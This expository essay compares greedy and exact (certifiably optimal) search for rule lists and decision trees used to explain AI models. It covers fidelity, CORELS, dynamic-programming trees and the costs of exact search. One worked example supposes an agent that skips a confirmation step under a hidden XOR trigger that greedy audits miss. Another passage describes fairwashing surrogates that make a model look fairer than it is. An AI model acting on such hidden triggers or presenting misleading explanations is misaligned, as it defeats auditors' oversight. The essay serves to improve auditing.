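# When exact optimality guarantees matter for safety-relevant explanations of AI behaviour

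## What a guarantee on an explanation can promise

In machine learning, an explanation is a small, readable object that describes part of what a larger, less readable system does. It may be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a logical formula or a piece of a neural network. Usually a program finds it by searching through many candidates. Most of these programs use greedy search, which takes the step that looks best at each point and does not revise it. Some use exact search, which examines or provably rules out every candidate in a stated class.

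Suppose an auditor receives a short rule that describes what an AI system does. A proof that the rule is the best possible matters if it could change the auditor's decision to pass the system, fail it or investigate further. Whether the proof could change that decision depends on what it covers.

### The objects and the forms

The simplest object to explain is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse". An agent, such as a program that steers a robot, has a policy, a learned or written rule for picking an action in each state. Researchers also ask which inputs make a single neuron in a neural network respond, or which subnetwork, called a circuit, is responsible for a particular behaviour.

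A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give an example with three rules that predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then yes for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no for everyone else. A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output. Any rule list can be rewritten as an equivalent decision tree, and vice versa. A rule set has no order, and its output is positive if any of its rules applies. A logical formula joins conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A circuit is an explanation that is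 itself part of the network.

### Fidelity and size

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to reproduce the outputs of a complex one, so that people can read it. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, write this as

$$\mathrm{fidelity}(e) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big(e(x) = b(x)\big)$$

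where *b* is the complex model, *e* the surrogate, *X* a finite set of inputs, and the term in the sum equals 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not. Fidelity is not accuracy. A surrogate that copies all of a model's mistakes has perfect fidelity.

For models that output probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) instead measures fidelity by the average squared difference between the model's output and the surrogate's. This average is taken over a chosen distribution of inputs, which may differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used to calculate it.

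Size is the number of rules in a list, leaves in a tree or components in a circuit. The two quantities pull against each other, and a search needs a rule for trading them. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the general form:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

Here *L* measures how far the surrogate *g* departs from the model *h*, *R* measures the size of *g*, and λ sets the penalty on size. If *L* is the share of cases where *g* and *h* disagree, *R* counts rules and λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only when it raises fidelity by more than one percentage point.

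Some audits already use surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates of clinical risk models that it could only query, with a median run of 16 minutes. For 28 of 32 models, its surrogates tracked the original more closely than an analyst's did, as measured by R², the share of variation reproduced. They were weakest on neural networks, where the lowest average R² for a model was 0.923. These figures compare one surrogate with another, but only a search with a proof can settle whether a closer one of the same size exists.

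### Optimality, validity and stability

An optimality guarantee, or certificate of optimality, is a proof that no candidate explanation in the stated class scores better on the stated objective and data. The optimality gap is the difference in score between the explanation found and the best one in the class, so a certified explanation has a gap of zero. A validity guarantee is a proof that an explanation holds for every input in a stated domain, including unsampled inputs. A stability guarantee is a proof that the explanation would stay the same under a bounded change to the data it was derived from.

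An invented example shows how much these differ. A lending model refuses every applicant with debts above 10,000 euros, and some others for more complicated reasons. In a sample of 100 applications, it refuses 20, ten of them from applicants with debts above 10,000 euros.

- Optimality alone: "Refuse if debts exceed 10,000, otherwise grant" agrees with the model on 90 applications, and an exact search shows that no other one-rule list agrees on more than 89. The rule is wrong about ten refusals, and replacing one application can put the runner-up ahead.
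- Validity alone: "The model refuses anyone under 30 with income below 20,000 and debts above 10,000" is true of every possible applicant. The debt condition would do by itself, and the program copied the other two from the first refused applicant in the sample, so that removing this person changes the rule.
- Stability alone: "Grant every application" comes from a program that returns the model's more common answer. It would survive the replacement of any 29 applications, but it is wrong about every refusal and scores below the debt rule.

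Some methods guarantee that an explanation is both valid and optimal. Vidal and Ferry distinguish "empirical" surrogates, which need to agree with the model only on a finite set of inputs, from "faithful" ones, which agree with it everywhere in the domain of interest. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that builds faithful surrogates for tree ensembles, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the output. The algorithm finds the smallest single tree that gives the same output as the ensemble on every input. Even checking that a proposed tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases.

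Optimality does not ensure stability. According to *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023), optimal trees are more stable than greedily built ones but still change when the data change slightly. This happens when many different trees have almost the same score, so a small change in the data can make a different tree optimal.

Stability guarantees also differ in what must stay the same. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) guarantees that the prediction for a given input is the same for every training set in a defined neighbourhood of the original, though the tree itself may differ. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees, with a stated level of confidence, that the explanation itself, a circuit, does not change when someone inserts, deletes or substitutes up to a fixed number of the examples that define the behaviour. *Formal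 Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit is valid, meaning that its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output across a continuous region of inputs. A circuit could have either of these two properties without the other.

### What a certificate of optimality is relative to

The definition of an optimal tree in Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, has all the conditions in one line:

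$$\min_{t \in T(D,d)} \; \big|\{(x,y) \in D : t(x) \neq y\}\big|$$

The optimal tree is the *t* that reaches this minimum. The data are *D*, a set of inputs *x* with labels *y*. The size limit is the depth *d*, the largest number of questions on any path. The set *T* contains only trees that compare one feature with one threshold at each step, which fixes the vocabulary. The objective is the number of errors, written between the bars. If the data, size limit, vocabulary or objective changes, the problem is different and the certificate no longer applies.

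*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that optimal trees are guaranteed to do best only on their training data, not on new cases. In the lending example, replacing a single application changed which tree was optimal.

A guarantee of optimality also depends on which features the tree may use, and this is easier to overlook. Most exact tree searches accept only yes-or-no features, so someone must first cut numbers such as income or age into ranges. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) does this by "threshold guessing", which keeps the cut-points that are useful in a larger reference model and gives up the guarantee of optimality on the original numbers. Brita and colleagues measured how much accuracy coarse cutting can lose, using trees of depth three on 16 datasets. On Occupancy, where the task is to tell from sensor readings whether a room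 is in use, cutting each feature at ten points left 45 yes-or-no features out of 19,709 possible ones. The tree certified as optimal on those 45 scored 98.3% on unseen data, compared with 98.9% for CART, a greedy algorithm from 1984 that could use any threshold, and 99.0% for an optimal tree with all thresholds. On Page, a dataset of document layouts, the three figures were 94.8%, 96.0% and 96.3%.

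These accuracies are on unseen data, so they do not directly measure the certified quantity. The coarse optimal trees beat CART on 11 of the 16 datasets, but on four datasets the tree proved optimal was less accurate than the greedy one.

Which rule list is optimal can depend on the size limit and the objective, even when the lending model stays the same. Suppose a three-rule list agrees with the model on 93 of the 100 applications. Under a limit of one rule, that list is not a candidate, and the debt rule keeps its certificate. Now suppose the limit is three rules and each list's score is its share of disagreements plus λ times its number of rules, with lower scores being better. With λ at 0.01, the debt rule scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and the longer list scores 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, so the longer list wins. With λ at 0.02, the scores are 0.12 and 0.13, so the debt rule wins.

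An objective can also include constraints that the reader of the explanation does not know about. Aïvodji and colleagues searched for high-fidelity surrogates subject to a cap on how unfair the surrogate may look. An exact search could correctly certify that a surrogate is optimal under that cap, and the surrogate would still make the model look fairer to an auditor than it is.

A certified explanation remains the best in its class if someone narrows the class without removing that explanation, for example by deleting features it never used. Any widening of the class requires a new search.

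### Explaining a model or replacing it

What a certificate means also depends on whether the simple model describes a complex model or replaces it. People have disagreed for years about which is preferable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known case for replacing it. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argued that a surrogate, a simple model that describes a black box, must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

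Rudin also argues that high agreement is not enough, because a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not.

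Rudin's proposed remedy was to use a readable model from the start. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list described earlier was about as accurate as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors. Rudin also raised the idea of a legal mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would prohibit black boxes where an equally good interpretable model exists.

One practical defence of after-the-fact explanation is that nobody can retrofit a readable design to an existing system, as *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. They cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system marked the image regions behind its output,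 but they also list experiments in which explanations made joint performance worse. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) would keep such explanations but test them systematically and limit what people may conclude from them.

Replacing a complex model with a readable one is most plausible for tables of meaningful features, where Rudin saw little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. For large language models, it is further off. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, find designs that keep competitive performance with a more readable internal structure, but some of the evidence comes from fairly small models, and the designs are far from a rule list that a judge could read. Vidal and Ferry take a middle position, preferring a readable model where possible and explaining a complex one afterwards where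 it predicts better. Born-again trees suit both approaches, since a tree that matches the ensemble on every input can either explain it or replace it.

When the simple model is a replacement, its labels are real outcomes, such as whether a person was arrested again. The certificate is then relevant to Rudin's mandate. A greedy search may well find a good readable model, which is enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists requires a search that accounts for every candidate. Angelino and colleagues gave this as a reason for building theirs. Even then, the result covers only one class of models and one training set, so a different kind of readable model might still succeed.

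To fit a surrogate, exact tree and rule learners only need to use the complex model's outputs as labels. An auditor who can query the system can collect as many of these labels as time allows. Suppose the surrogate reaches a fidelity of only 0.9. The auditor needs a certificate of optimality to know that the class contains no better rule, rather than that the search missed one. With that certificate, the auditor should allow longer rules or other features instead of running a better search program. Rudin's objection about features still applies, because the best possible surrogate of COMPAS could mention race even if COMPAS does not use it.

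## How greedy rule learners work and where they fail

Finding the most accurate decision tree of a given size is NP-hard, so most early tree learners were greedy, and greedy programs are still widely used. The best known are CART and Ross Quinlan's C4.5 (1993), which both build a tree from the top down.

### Growing a tree from the top

The program starts with all the cases in a single group, the root of the tree. It tries every available question, such as "are debts above 10,000 euros?", and scores how cleanly each one separates the outputs. It splits the cases using the question with the best score, then repeats this inside each new group. It stops splitting a group when all its cases have the same output, when the tree reaches a depth limit, or when no question improves the score enough. Many programs then prune the tree by removing branches that add size without enough benefit, often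 judging the benefit on cases held back for this purpose.

The score comes from a measure of impurity, or how mixed a group is. Let *p* be the share of cases in the group with a positive output. CART uses the Gini index and C4.5 uses entropy, here scaled so that both run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{Gini}(p) = 4p(1-p) \qquad\quad \mathrm{Entropy}(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Both are 0 when every case has the same output and 1 when the outputs split evenly. A question's gain is the group's impurity before the split minus the average impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by size. The choice of formula seems to matter little. Murthy and Salzberg's *Decision Tree Induction* compared the usual measures on more than 130,000 synthetic datasets and found no statistically significant difference in the resulting trees.

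An auditor wants high fidelity, so the natural score would be the number of cases where the tree matches the model. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, explain why greedy programs avoid this score. Suppose a group holds 100 loan applications, of which the model refused 20. A question about debts divides them into 50 applications with no refusals and 50 with 20 refusals. A question about birthdays divides them into two groups of 50 with ten refusals each. After either split, the best prediction in both groups is still "grant", and the tree is wrong 20 times. Neither question improves accuracy, but the debt question puts all the refusals in one half of the data, where a further question may isolate them. The Gini index captures this difference, falling from 0.64 to 0.48 for debts and staying at 0.64 for birthdays.

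Gini and entropy are strictly concave, which means that the curve between any two of its points lies above the straight line joining them, so every split that changes the class proportions lowers the average. The error rate is two straight lines that meet at one half, so it does not change when the proportions in both new groups stay on the same side of one half.

Impurity is therefore a proxy for fidelity, and sometimes a poor one. For example, entropy rates two leaves of four cases, one pure and one half wrong, as better than one leaf of eight cases with a single error, even though the two leaves contain two errors. An exact search can optimise fidelity directly. In experiments by van der Linden and colleagues, greedy learners did best with strictly concave objectives, while exact learners did best with ones that were not strictly concave.

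### Rule lists and beams

Greedy rule learners find one good rule, delete the cases it covers and look for the next rule among the rest, a method called sequential covering. RIPPER, introduced in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995), begins each round by randomly dividing the remaining cases, two thirds for growing a rule and one third for pruning it. Growing starts from a rule with no conditions and adds whichever condition brings the most information gain, until the rule covers no negative cases in the growing set. Pruning then deletes conditions from the end of the rule if this raises (*p* − *n*)/(*p* + *n*), where *p* and *n* are the numbers of positive and negative cases that the rule covers in the pruning set. RIPPER stops adding rules when no positive cases remain, or when the description of the rules and their exceptions is more than 64 bits longer than the shortest so far.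 It then compares each rule with a newly grown replacement and an extended version, and keeps whichever makes the whole description shortest. With two rounds of this revision, RIPPER processed 500,000 examples of an artificial problem in 61 minutes of computing time. Cohen estimated that C4.5rules, which extracts its rules from trees, would have needed about 79 years.

At each step, beam search extends every candidate it holds, scores the results and keeps the best *B*. With *B* = 1 this is ordinary greedy search, and the amount of computation rises in proportion to *B*, as Goessling and Kang (2015) note in *Directional Decision Lists*. Researchers also use beam search to find formulas that describe neurons.

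### A trigger that greedy search misses

Suppose an agent's log holds 1,000 decisions. The agent skips a confirmation step exactly when either the task is overdue (A) or the user is an administrator (B), but not both. This pattern is an "exclusive or" (XOR). The log also records whether the request arrived in the afternoon (C), which the agent does not use. All four combinations of A and B are equally common, and within each, C happens to match the agent's behaviour in 60% of decisions.

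| A | B | What the agent does | Decisions with C | Decisions without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | confirms | 100 | 150 |
| no | yes | skips | 150 | 100 |
| yes | no | skips | 150 | 100 |
| yes | yes | confirms | 100 | 150 |

The agent skips confirmation in 500 of the 1,000 decisions, so the Gini index at the root is 1. A greedy program scores the three possible questions as follows:

- **A:** The agent skips in 250 of the 500 decisions with A and in 250 of the 500 without it. Both groups have an impurity of 1, so the gain is 0.
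- **B:** The counts are the same as for A, so the gain is again 0.
- **C:** The agent skips in 300 of the 500 decisions with C and in 200 of the 500 without it. Both groups have an impurity of 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, so the gain is 0.04.

Entropy gives gains of 0, 0 and 0.029, and accuracy would favour C too. The program therefore puts C at the root.

At the next level, 300 of the 500 decisions with C are skips. Splitting them on A gives two groups of 250 with 150 skips each, and splitting on B does the same. Neither split has any gain, and the same is true for the decisions without C. The program may stop here or split on A or B anyway, but the tree still predicts "skip" wherever C holds and "confirm" wherever it does not. The finished depth-2 tree is right on 600 decisions.

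The best depth-2 tree splits on A first, then on B in both branches, and gets all 1,000 cases right. The optimality gap of 0.4 in fidelity arises because the split on A is useless without the split on B.

Whether the task is overdue and who the user is together predict every skip, and moving a request to the morning would not change any decision. An auditor who reads the greedy tree would instead conclude that the agent depends weakly on the time of day and has no sharp trigger. The fidelity of 0.6 does show that the tree explains little. However, an agent that skipped at random, in 60% of afternoon decisions and 40% of the others, would produce the same tree with the same fidelity. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the greedy tree whether the agent is erratic or has an exact trigger, and might well treat the two cases differently.

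The trigger is hidden because A and B are evenly spread. If A held in 750 of the 1,000 decisions, B would have a gain of 0.25 and the program would test it first. An auditor who can choose the agent's inputs could create that imbalance, but one who has only the log cannot collect new cases.

### How bad the greedy tree can be

Changing the impurity formula would not help, because the XOR of two features gives zero gain under every impurity function, as Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) point out in *Top-down induction of decision trees*. When the data have *n* features, a greedy program may build a tree whose size grows exponentially with *n* before it does any better than guessing, although the best tree has four leaves. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* proves that, for any depth limit, there are data on which a greedy tree's accuracy is barely above 50% while another tree within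 the same limit has accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%.

Later steps do not correct a bad first split, because the program never returns to the root. Pruning only removes branches from the bottom. A program can quickly find the best pruned version of a given tree, but in the confirmation log every pruned version with more than one leaf still has C at the top. RIPPER's revisions go further, but they change one rule at a time and leave the others in place. Esmeir and Markovitch observe in *Lookahead-based Algorithms for Anytime Induction of Decision Trees* that greedy learners take a fixed amount of time and cannot use extra time to produce a better tree.

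More data may not help much either. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) studies trees that predict a number from *d* yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. In an XOR, each relevant feature is undetectable until the tree has split on the other. The number of cases needed to learn such a function grows exponentially with *d* for a greedy program, but only with the logarithm of *d* for the tree that fits the data best.

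Tan and colleagues also worked out which functions greedy learners have trouble with. With each feature coded as +1 or −1, a function can be written as a sum of products of features. Greedy learning succeeds, apart from some special choices of coefficients, if the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. The function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ meets this condition. XOR, which is *x*₁*x*₂, fails because its only term adds two features at once. Adding a weak single-feature term helps only partly. If the first term is α*x*₁ with a small α, a greedy program needs at least on the order of 1/α² cases, or roughly 10,000 when α is 0.01.

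Boley, Teshuva and colleagues (2021), in *Better Short than Greedy*, fitted collections of rules to a noisy version of XOR and its extensions to more features. More data did not improve the collections found greedily. Only adding many more rules did, which defeats the purpose of a short explanation.

XOR may be rare in real behaviour, but greedy search can also fail on monotone behaviour, where switching a condition on never turns a skip into a confirmation. Many real relationships are monotone, and greedy search can learn some of them. If the agent skipped confirmation only when A and B both held, for example, A alone would have a gain of 0.25, and the greedy program would find the rule. But *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) proves that for some monotone functions, a small tree is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, while a greedy tree is wrong on at least 49% even if it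 is allowed to grow far larger. This result holds for every impurity function.

Some results favour greedy search. Kearns and Mansour (1996) proved in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms* that top-down learners reach any desired accuracy if single questions keep giving at least a slight advantage over guessing, a condition that XOR breaks. Murthy and Salzberg generated random trees and tested whether greedy programs could recover them from examples. For trees with 64 leaves and 1,600 examples, the greedy trees had 76 leaves on average and classified 96.4% of new cases correctly. On real data, the average gap in accuracy between greedy and optimal trees is one or two percentage points. The theorems show that a large gap is possible, not that it is common, but an auditor can't tell from a greedy tree alone whether its gap is large.

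### What look-ahead and wider beams repair

Look-ahead scores a question by what the tree could achieve after one or more further questions. In the confirmation log, looking one question further is enough, because A followed by B separates the outputs perfectly. If the agent skipped whenever an odd number of three conditions held, the program would have to consider three questions together. With 100 features, there are about 10,000 ordered pairs to try and about a million ordered triples. *Skewing* (Page and Ray, 2003) describes look-ahead as the standard remedy for such functions, but says it works only when very few features are involved.

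Early results for look-ahead were discouraging. Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction*, found that greedy trees were just as accurate as look-ahead trees, which were sometimes both larger and less accurate. One likely reason is that the older programs still minimised impurity, only one step later, rather than the errors of the finished tree. The 2025 algorithm SPLIT searches the first few levels exhaustively, assumes that greedy splits will complete the tree, and scores each option by the errors and size of the finished tree. On the training data, its score can never be worse than that of a greedy entropy-based tree under the same constraints. The approach is efficient because greedy choices do most of their damage near the root. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, considers one split at a time. It would solve the confirmation log, but it could fail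 on the three-condition trigger, because splitting on any one condition leaves an XOR of the other two.

Another remedy is to try more features at each node. *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023) proposes Top-*k*, which tries the *k* highest-scoring features, builds a tree from each and keeps the most accurate. In the confirmation log, Top-2 tries C and either A or B, so it finds the perfect tree. If the log had another feature, D, that also matched the behaviour 60% of the time, independently of C, Top-2 would try C and D instead and again get only 600 decisions right. For every *k*, there are data on which Top-*k* does little better than guessing, but trying one more feature per node brings accuracy close to 100%.

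Beams can also fill up with bad candidates. In an example from Goessling and Kang, the task is to learn from finished tic-tac-toe boards whether player X has won. Eight rules suffice, one for each line of three. Greedy search starts by describing how O wins, because this raises the score faster at first, and then gets stuck on the draws. A beam would need more than 100 places to find the eight rules, since many slightly different lists start in the same wrong way. Plain greedy search does find them if the user specifies that the rules must describe X's wins. If it is unclear which outcome is easier to describe, the user can run the program once for each.

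A wider search can also make predictions worse, because a program that tries more candidate rules is more likely to find one that fits the sample by luck. *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, 1995) found that more extensive rule search lowered accuracy on new cases in many real domains. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) found that the effect depends on the scoring measure, and that measures suited to greedy search usually gain nothing from a wider beam. An auditor who can query the model can partly guard against lucky fits by labelling more inputs and checking the rule on them.

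These methods give the auditor no way to know when to stop widening the search. With C and D in the log, Top-2 returns a tree that is right on 600 decisions, and nothing in its output shows that a perfect tree lies just outside the options it tried. If *k* equals the number of features, Top-*k* misses nothing, but it then has to solve up to (2*k*)^*h* subproblems for a tree of depth *h*, or up to 320 billion for 100 features and depth five.

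## How exact rule learners find the best model and prove it

An exact search can find the best model without scoring every candidate. It sorts the candidates into groups and calculates an upper limit on the scores in each group. If the best candidate found so far has a score at least as high as that limit, the program discards the whole group. This method is called branch and bound. Once no group is left, the best candidate found is optimal, and the reasons for discarding the others make up the proof.

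### Certified rule lists

CORELS, which Angelino and colleagues first presented in 2017, uses branch and bound to find the best ordered list of rules that can be built from a set of conditions prepared in advance. In the reoffending data from Broward County, each person had 13 yes-or-no features, such as "male" or "aged 18 to 20", and the researchers combined these into about 122 conditions of one or two features each. The certificate covers only lists built from these conditions, so it doesn't cover lists with a rule that joins three features.

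As before, a list's score is its share of errors, or of disagreements with the model, plus λ for each rule, and lower is better. Scoring every list is rarely practical. For example, 100 candidate rules can form about 9 billion ordered lists of five (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96).

CORELS builds its lists from the top, one rule at a time. The rules placed so far form a prefix. Because the first rule that applies determines the output, rules added below a prefix cannot change the output for any case that the prefix already covers. Its errors on those cases are permanent, and every added rule costs another λ. At best, the longer list gets all the remaining cases right. This gives a lower bound on the score of every list that begins with the prefix:

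$$b = \frac{\text{errors on the cases the prefix covers}}{N} + \lambda K$$

Here *N* is the total number of cases and *K* is the number of rules in the prefix. Extending the prefix can raise *b* but never lower it.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, λ is 0.01 and the best score so far is 0.16. A prefix of three rules is wrong on 140 of the cases it covers. Its bound is 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17, so neither this prefix nor any extension can improve on the best score. If lists may have up to five rules, there are 97 ways to add one rule and 97 × 96 ways to add two. This comparison therefore removes 9,410 lists, including the one with three rules.

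The whole search takes five steps:

1. Store any known list as the best so far, perhaps one from a greedy program, and put the empty prefix in a queue.
2. Take a prefix from the queue and discard it if its bound is no lower than the best score.
3. Otherwise, turn the prefix into a full list by giving all uncovered cases their more common output. If this list has a better score than the stored one, store it instead.
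4. Add every extension of the prefix by one unused rule to the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

This basic bound would still leave too many prefixes to search, so CORELS adds several others. One relies on each added rule raising the bound by at least λ. If the three-rule prefix were wrong on 125 cases, its bound would be 0.155, which is below 0.16, but a fourth rule would bring it to at least 0.165. CORELS therefore scores the list that stops at three rules and never extends it. Another bound requires each rule in an optimal list to correctly classify at least 1% of all cases when λ is 0.01, because otherwise deleting the rule would improve the score. For the same reason, the program can leave very rare conditions out of the stock without losing the optimal list.

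CORELS also narrows the search when two prefixes contain the same rules in a different order. Both cover the same cases, so CORELS extends only the more accurate one. With 100 candidate rules and lists of up to five rules, this lowers the maximum number of prefixes from 9.1 billion to 390 million.

Finally, some cases match exactly the same candidate rules but have different outputs. Any rule list gives all the cases in such a group the same prediction, so it gets at least as many wrong as have the less common output. CORELS can count these errors in advance. With surrogates, this happens when the model gives different outputs for a 26-year-old and a 40-year-old but the features only record "aged 26 to 45".

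Angelino and colleagues switched off these devices one at a time to measure how much each one helped. On the reoffending data, CORELS normally finished in about a minute, but without the bound for identical-looking cases it ran for over two hours and hit its memory limit before finishing. On records of police stops in New York, the same bound made the search only about four times faster, while the saving on rule order made it at least 68 times faster. It is therefore hard to predict from the size of a dataset alone how long a proof will take.

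With all its optimizations enabled, CORELS needed about 28 million bound calculations and 36 seconds on a laptop for the reoffending data. Scoring every list of up to five rules would have taken nine hours and, without the bounds, would not have ruled out a better list with more rules. Scoring every list of up to ten rules would have taken 21 million years.

### Optimal trees by dynamic programming

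A tree has a property that makes exact search easier. Once the first question has divided the cases, the best subtree for one side does not depend on what happens on the other. A program can solve the two sides separately and add up the errors, an approach called dynamic programming. Let *T*(*D*, *d*) be the fewest errors that a tree of depth *d* can make on the cases *D*. van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, write the recursion as

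$$T(D,d) = \begin{cases} \min\{|D^+|,\,|D^-|\} & d = 0 \\ \min_{f}\,\{\,T(D_f,\,d-1) + T(D_{\bar f},\,d-1)\,\} & d > 0 \end{cases}$$

At depth 0, the tree is a single leaf that gives the more common output, so its number of errors is the smaller of *D*⁺, the number of positive cases, and *D*⁻, the number of negative cases. At greater depths, the program tries every feature *f*, splits the cases into those with and without *f*, and finds the best tree for each part with one level fewer.

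In the confirmation log from the previous section, the agent skips when exactly one of A (overdue task) and B (administrator) holds, but greedy search put C (time of day) at the root. For a tree of depth two, the recursion compares these totals instead:

- **C at the root:** The best subtree on each side makes 200 errors, for a total of 400.
- **A at the root:** Asking B on each side separates the outputs perfectly, for a total of 0.
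- **B at the root:** Asking A on each side also gives 0.

The recursion judges A by the best tree that can follow it, so it finds the trigger.

Many branches of the search lead to the same group of cases. For example, the program reaches the overdue tasks of ordinary users whether it applies question A before B or B before A. It stores the solution for each group and depth in a cache and reuses it when the same combination comes up again. Five questions can come in 120 orders, so a cache can save a lot of repeated work in deeper trees.

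The program then uses bounds to discard questions that cannot lead to a better tree. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* explains the method for trees with a penalty λ on each leaf. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the program has already found the tree that tests A and then B. This tree has four leaves and no errors, so it scores 0.04. The program next considers C at the root. On each side of C, a single leaf would be wrong on 200 of the 1,000 decisions and add 0.21 to the score. Splitting again would take at least two leaves and add at least 0.02. The two sides together therefore add at least 0.04, so a tree with C at the root can at best tie. The program can discard all such trees before trying any question below C.

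Nijssen and Fromont built the first program of this kind for optimal trees, DL8, in 2007. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) introduced OSDT in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* and called it the first practical algorithm for optimal trees on yes-or-no features. OSDT and its successor GOSDT (2020) penalise leaves as CORELS penalises rules. DL8.5 (2020) added branch and bound and better caching to DL8. MurTree (2022) added a fast routine for trees of depth two and a bound based on similarity. If two groups differ by ten cases, the fewest possible errors on them can differ by at most ten.

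STreeD, the 2023 program of van der Linden and colleagues, extends the recursion to any objective for which the best subtree on one branch does not depend on choices made in other branches. An auditor could, for example, count a missed refusal as five times worse than a false one. STreeD can also search under a cap on the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The researchers tested this with a cap of 1% on 12 datasets, for trees up to depth three. Exact search can therefore find surrogates that look fair, like those of Aïvodji and colleagues, at least when the trees are small. The added flexibility makes the search only a little slower. On 25 datasets at depths four and five, STreeD was more than six times faster than DL8.5 on average, and MurTree was 1.25 times faster than STreeD.

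### General-purpose solvers

Integer programming is slower than dynamic programming but more flexible. The researcher describes the tree with equations and inequalities over whole-number variables, which record the question at each node and the leaf that each case reaches. A standard solver then runs branch and bound, taking its lower bounds from an easier version of the problem in which the variables may be fractions. This approach allows any threshold on a numerical feature, extra constraints, and objectives that dynamic programming cannot split by branch, including some for agents' policies. However, the bounds are weak, and the solver does not exploit the fact that subtrees are independent, as van der Linden and colleagues explain in their 2024 comparison of optimal and greedy trees. Integer programs can take several hours on medium-sized datasets, even for trees of depth three. Satisfiability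 solvers, which look for true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions, can find the smallest tree with no errors, and a variant called MaxSAT finds the most accurate tree of a given size. They also scale poorly to large datasets. Researchers are still looking for better formulations, as in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026).

Exact search also applies to models other than lists and trees. Vidal and Ferry describe optimal decision diagrams, in which branches can merge again after they separate. Suppose an agent acts whenever an odd number of ten conditions hold. A tree needs 1,024 leaves to express this. A diagram needs only 19 questions, because it can merge branches whose counts so far are both odd or both even. A certificate that no small tree fits the agent would be correct, but an auditor should not conclude from it that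 the behaviour has no short description.

### What exact search costs

Finding the best tree of limited size is NP-hard, so no known set of bounds keeps the search short on every dataset. The running time of dynamic programming grows only in proportion to the number of cases, but much more steeply with the depth of the tree and the number of features. van der Linden and colleagues timed STreeD on artificial data generated from random trees. At depths two and three, it took at most minutes for every size they tried, up to 300 features and a million cases. At depth four, the limits became visible:

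| Yes-or-no features | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | seconds | seconds | seconds | minutes |
| 100 | seconds | seconds | seconds | minutes |
| 150 | seconds | seconds | minutes | minutes |
| 200 | seconds | seconds | minutes | over 2 hours |
| 250 | minutes | minutes | minutes | over 2 hours |
| 300 | minutes | minutes | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

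Real systems may be harder than these artificial ones. When a nearly perfect small tree exists, the program can compare alternatives against that tree's very good score and discard most of them early. It can rule out fewer early on when even the best tree makes many errors.

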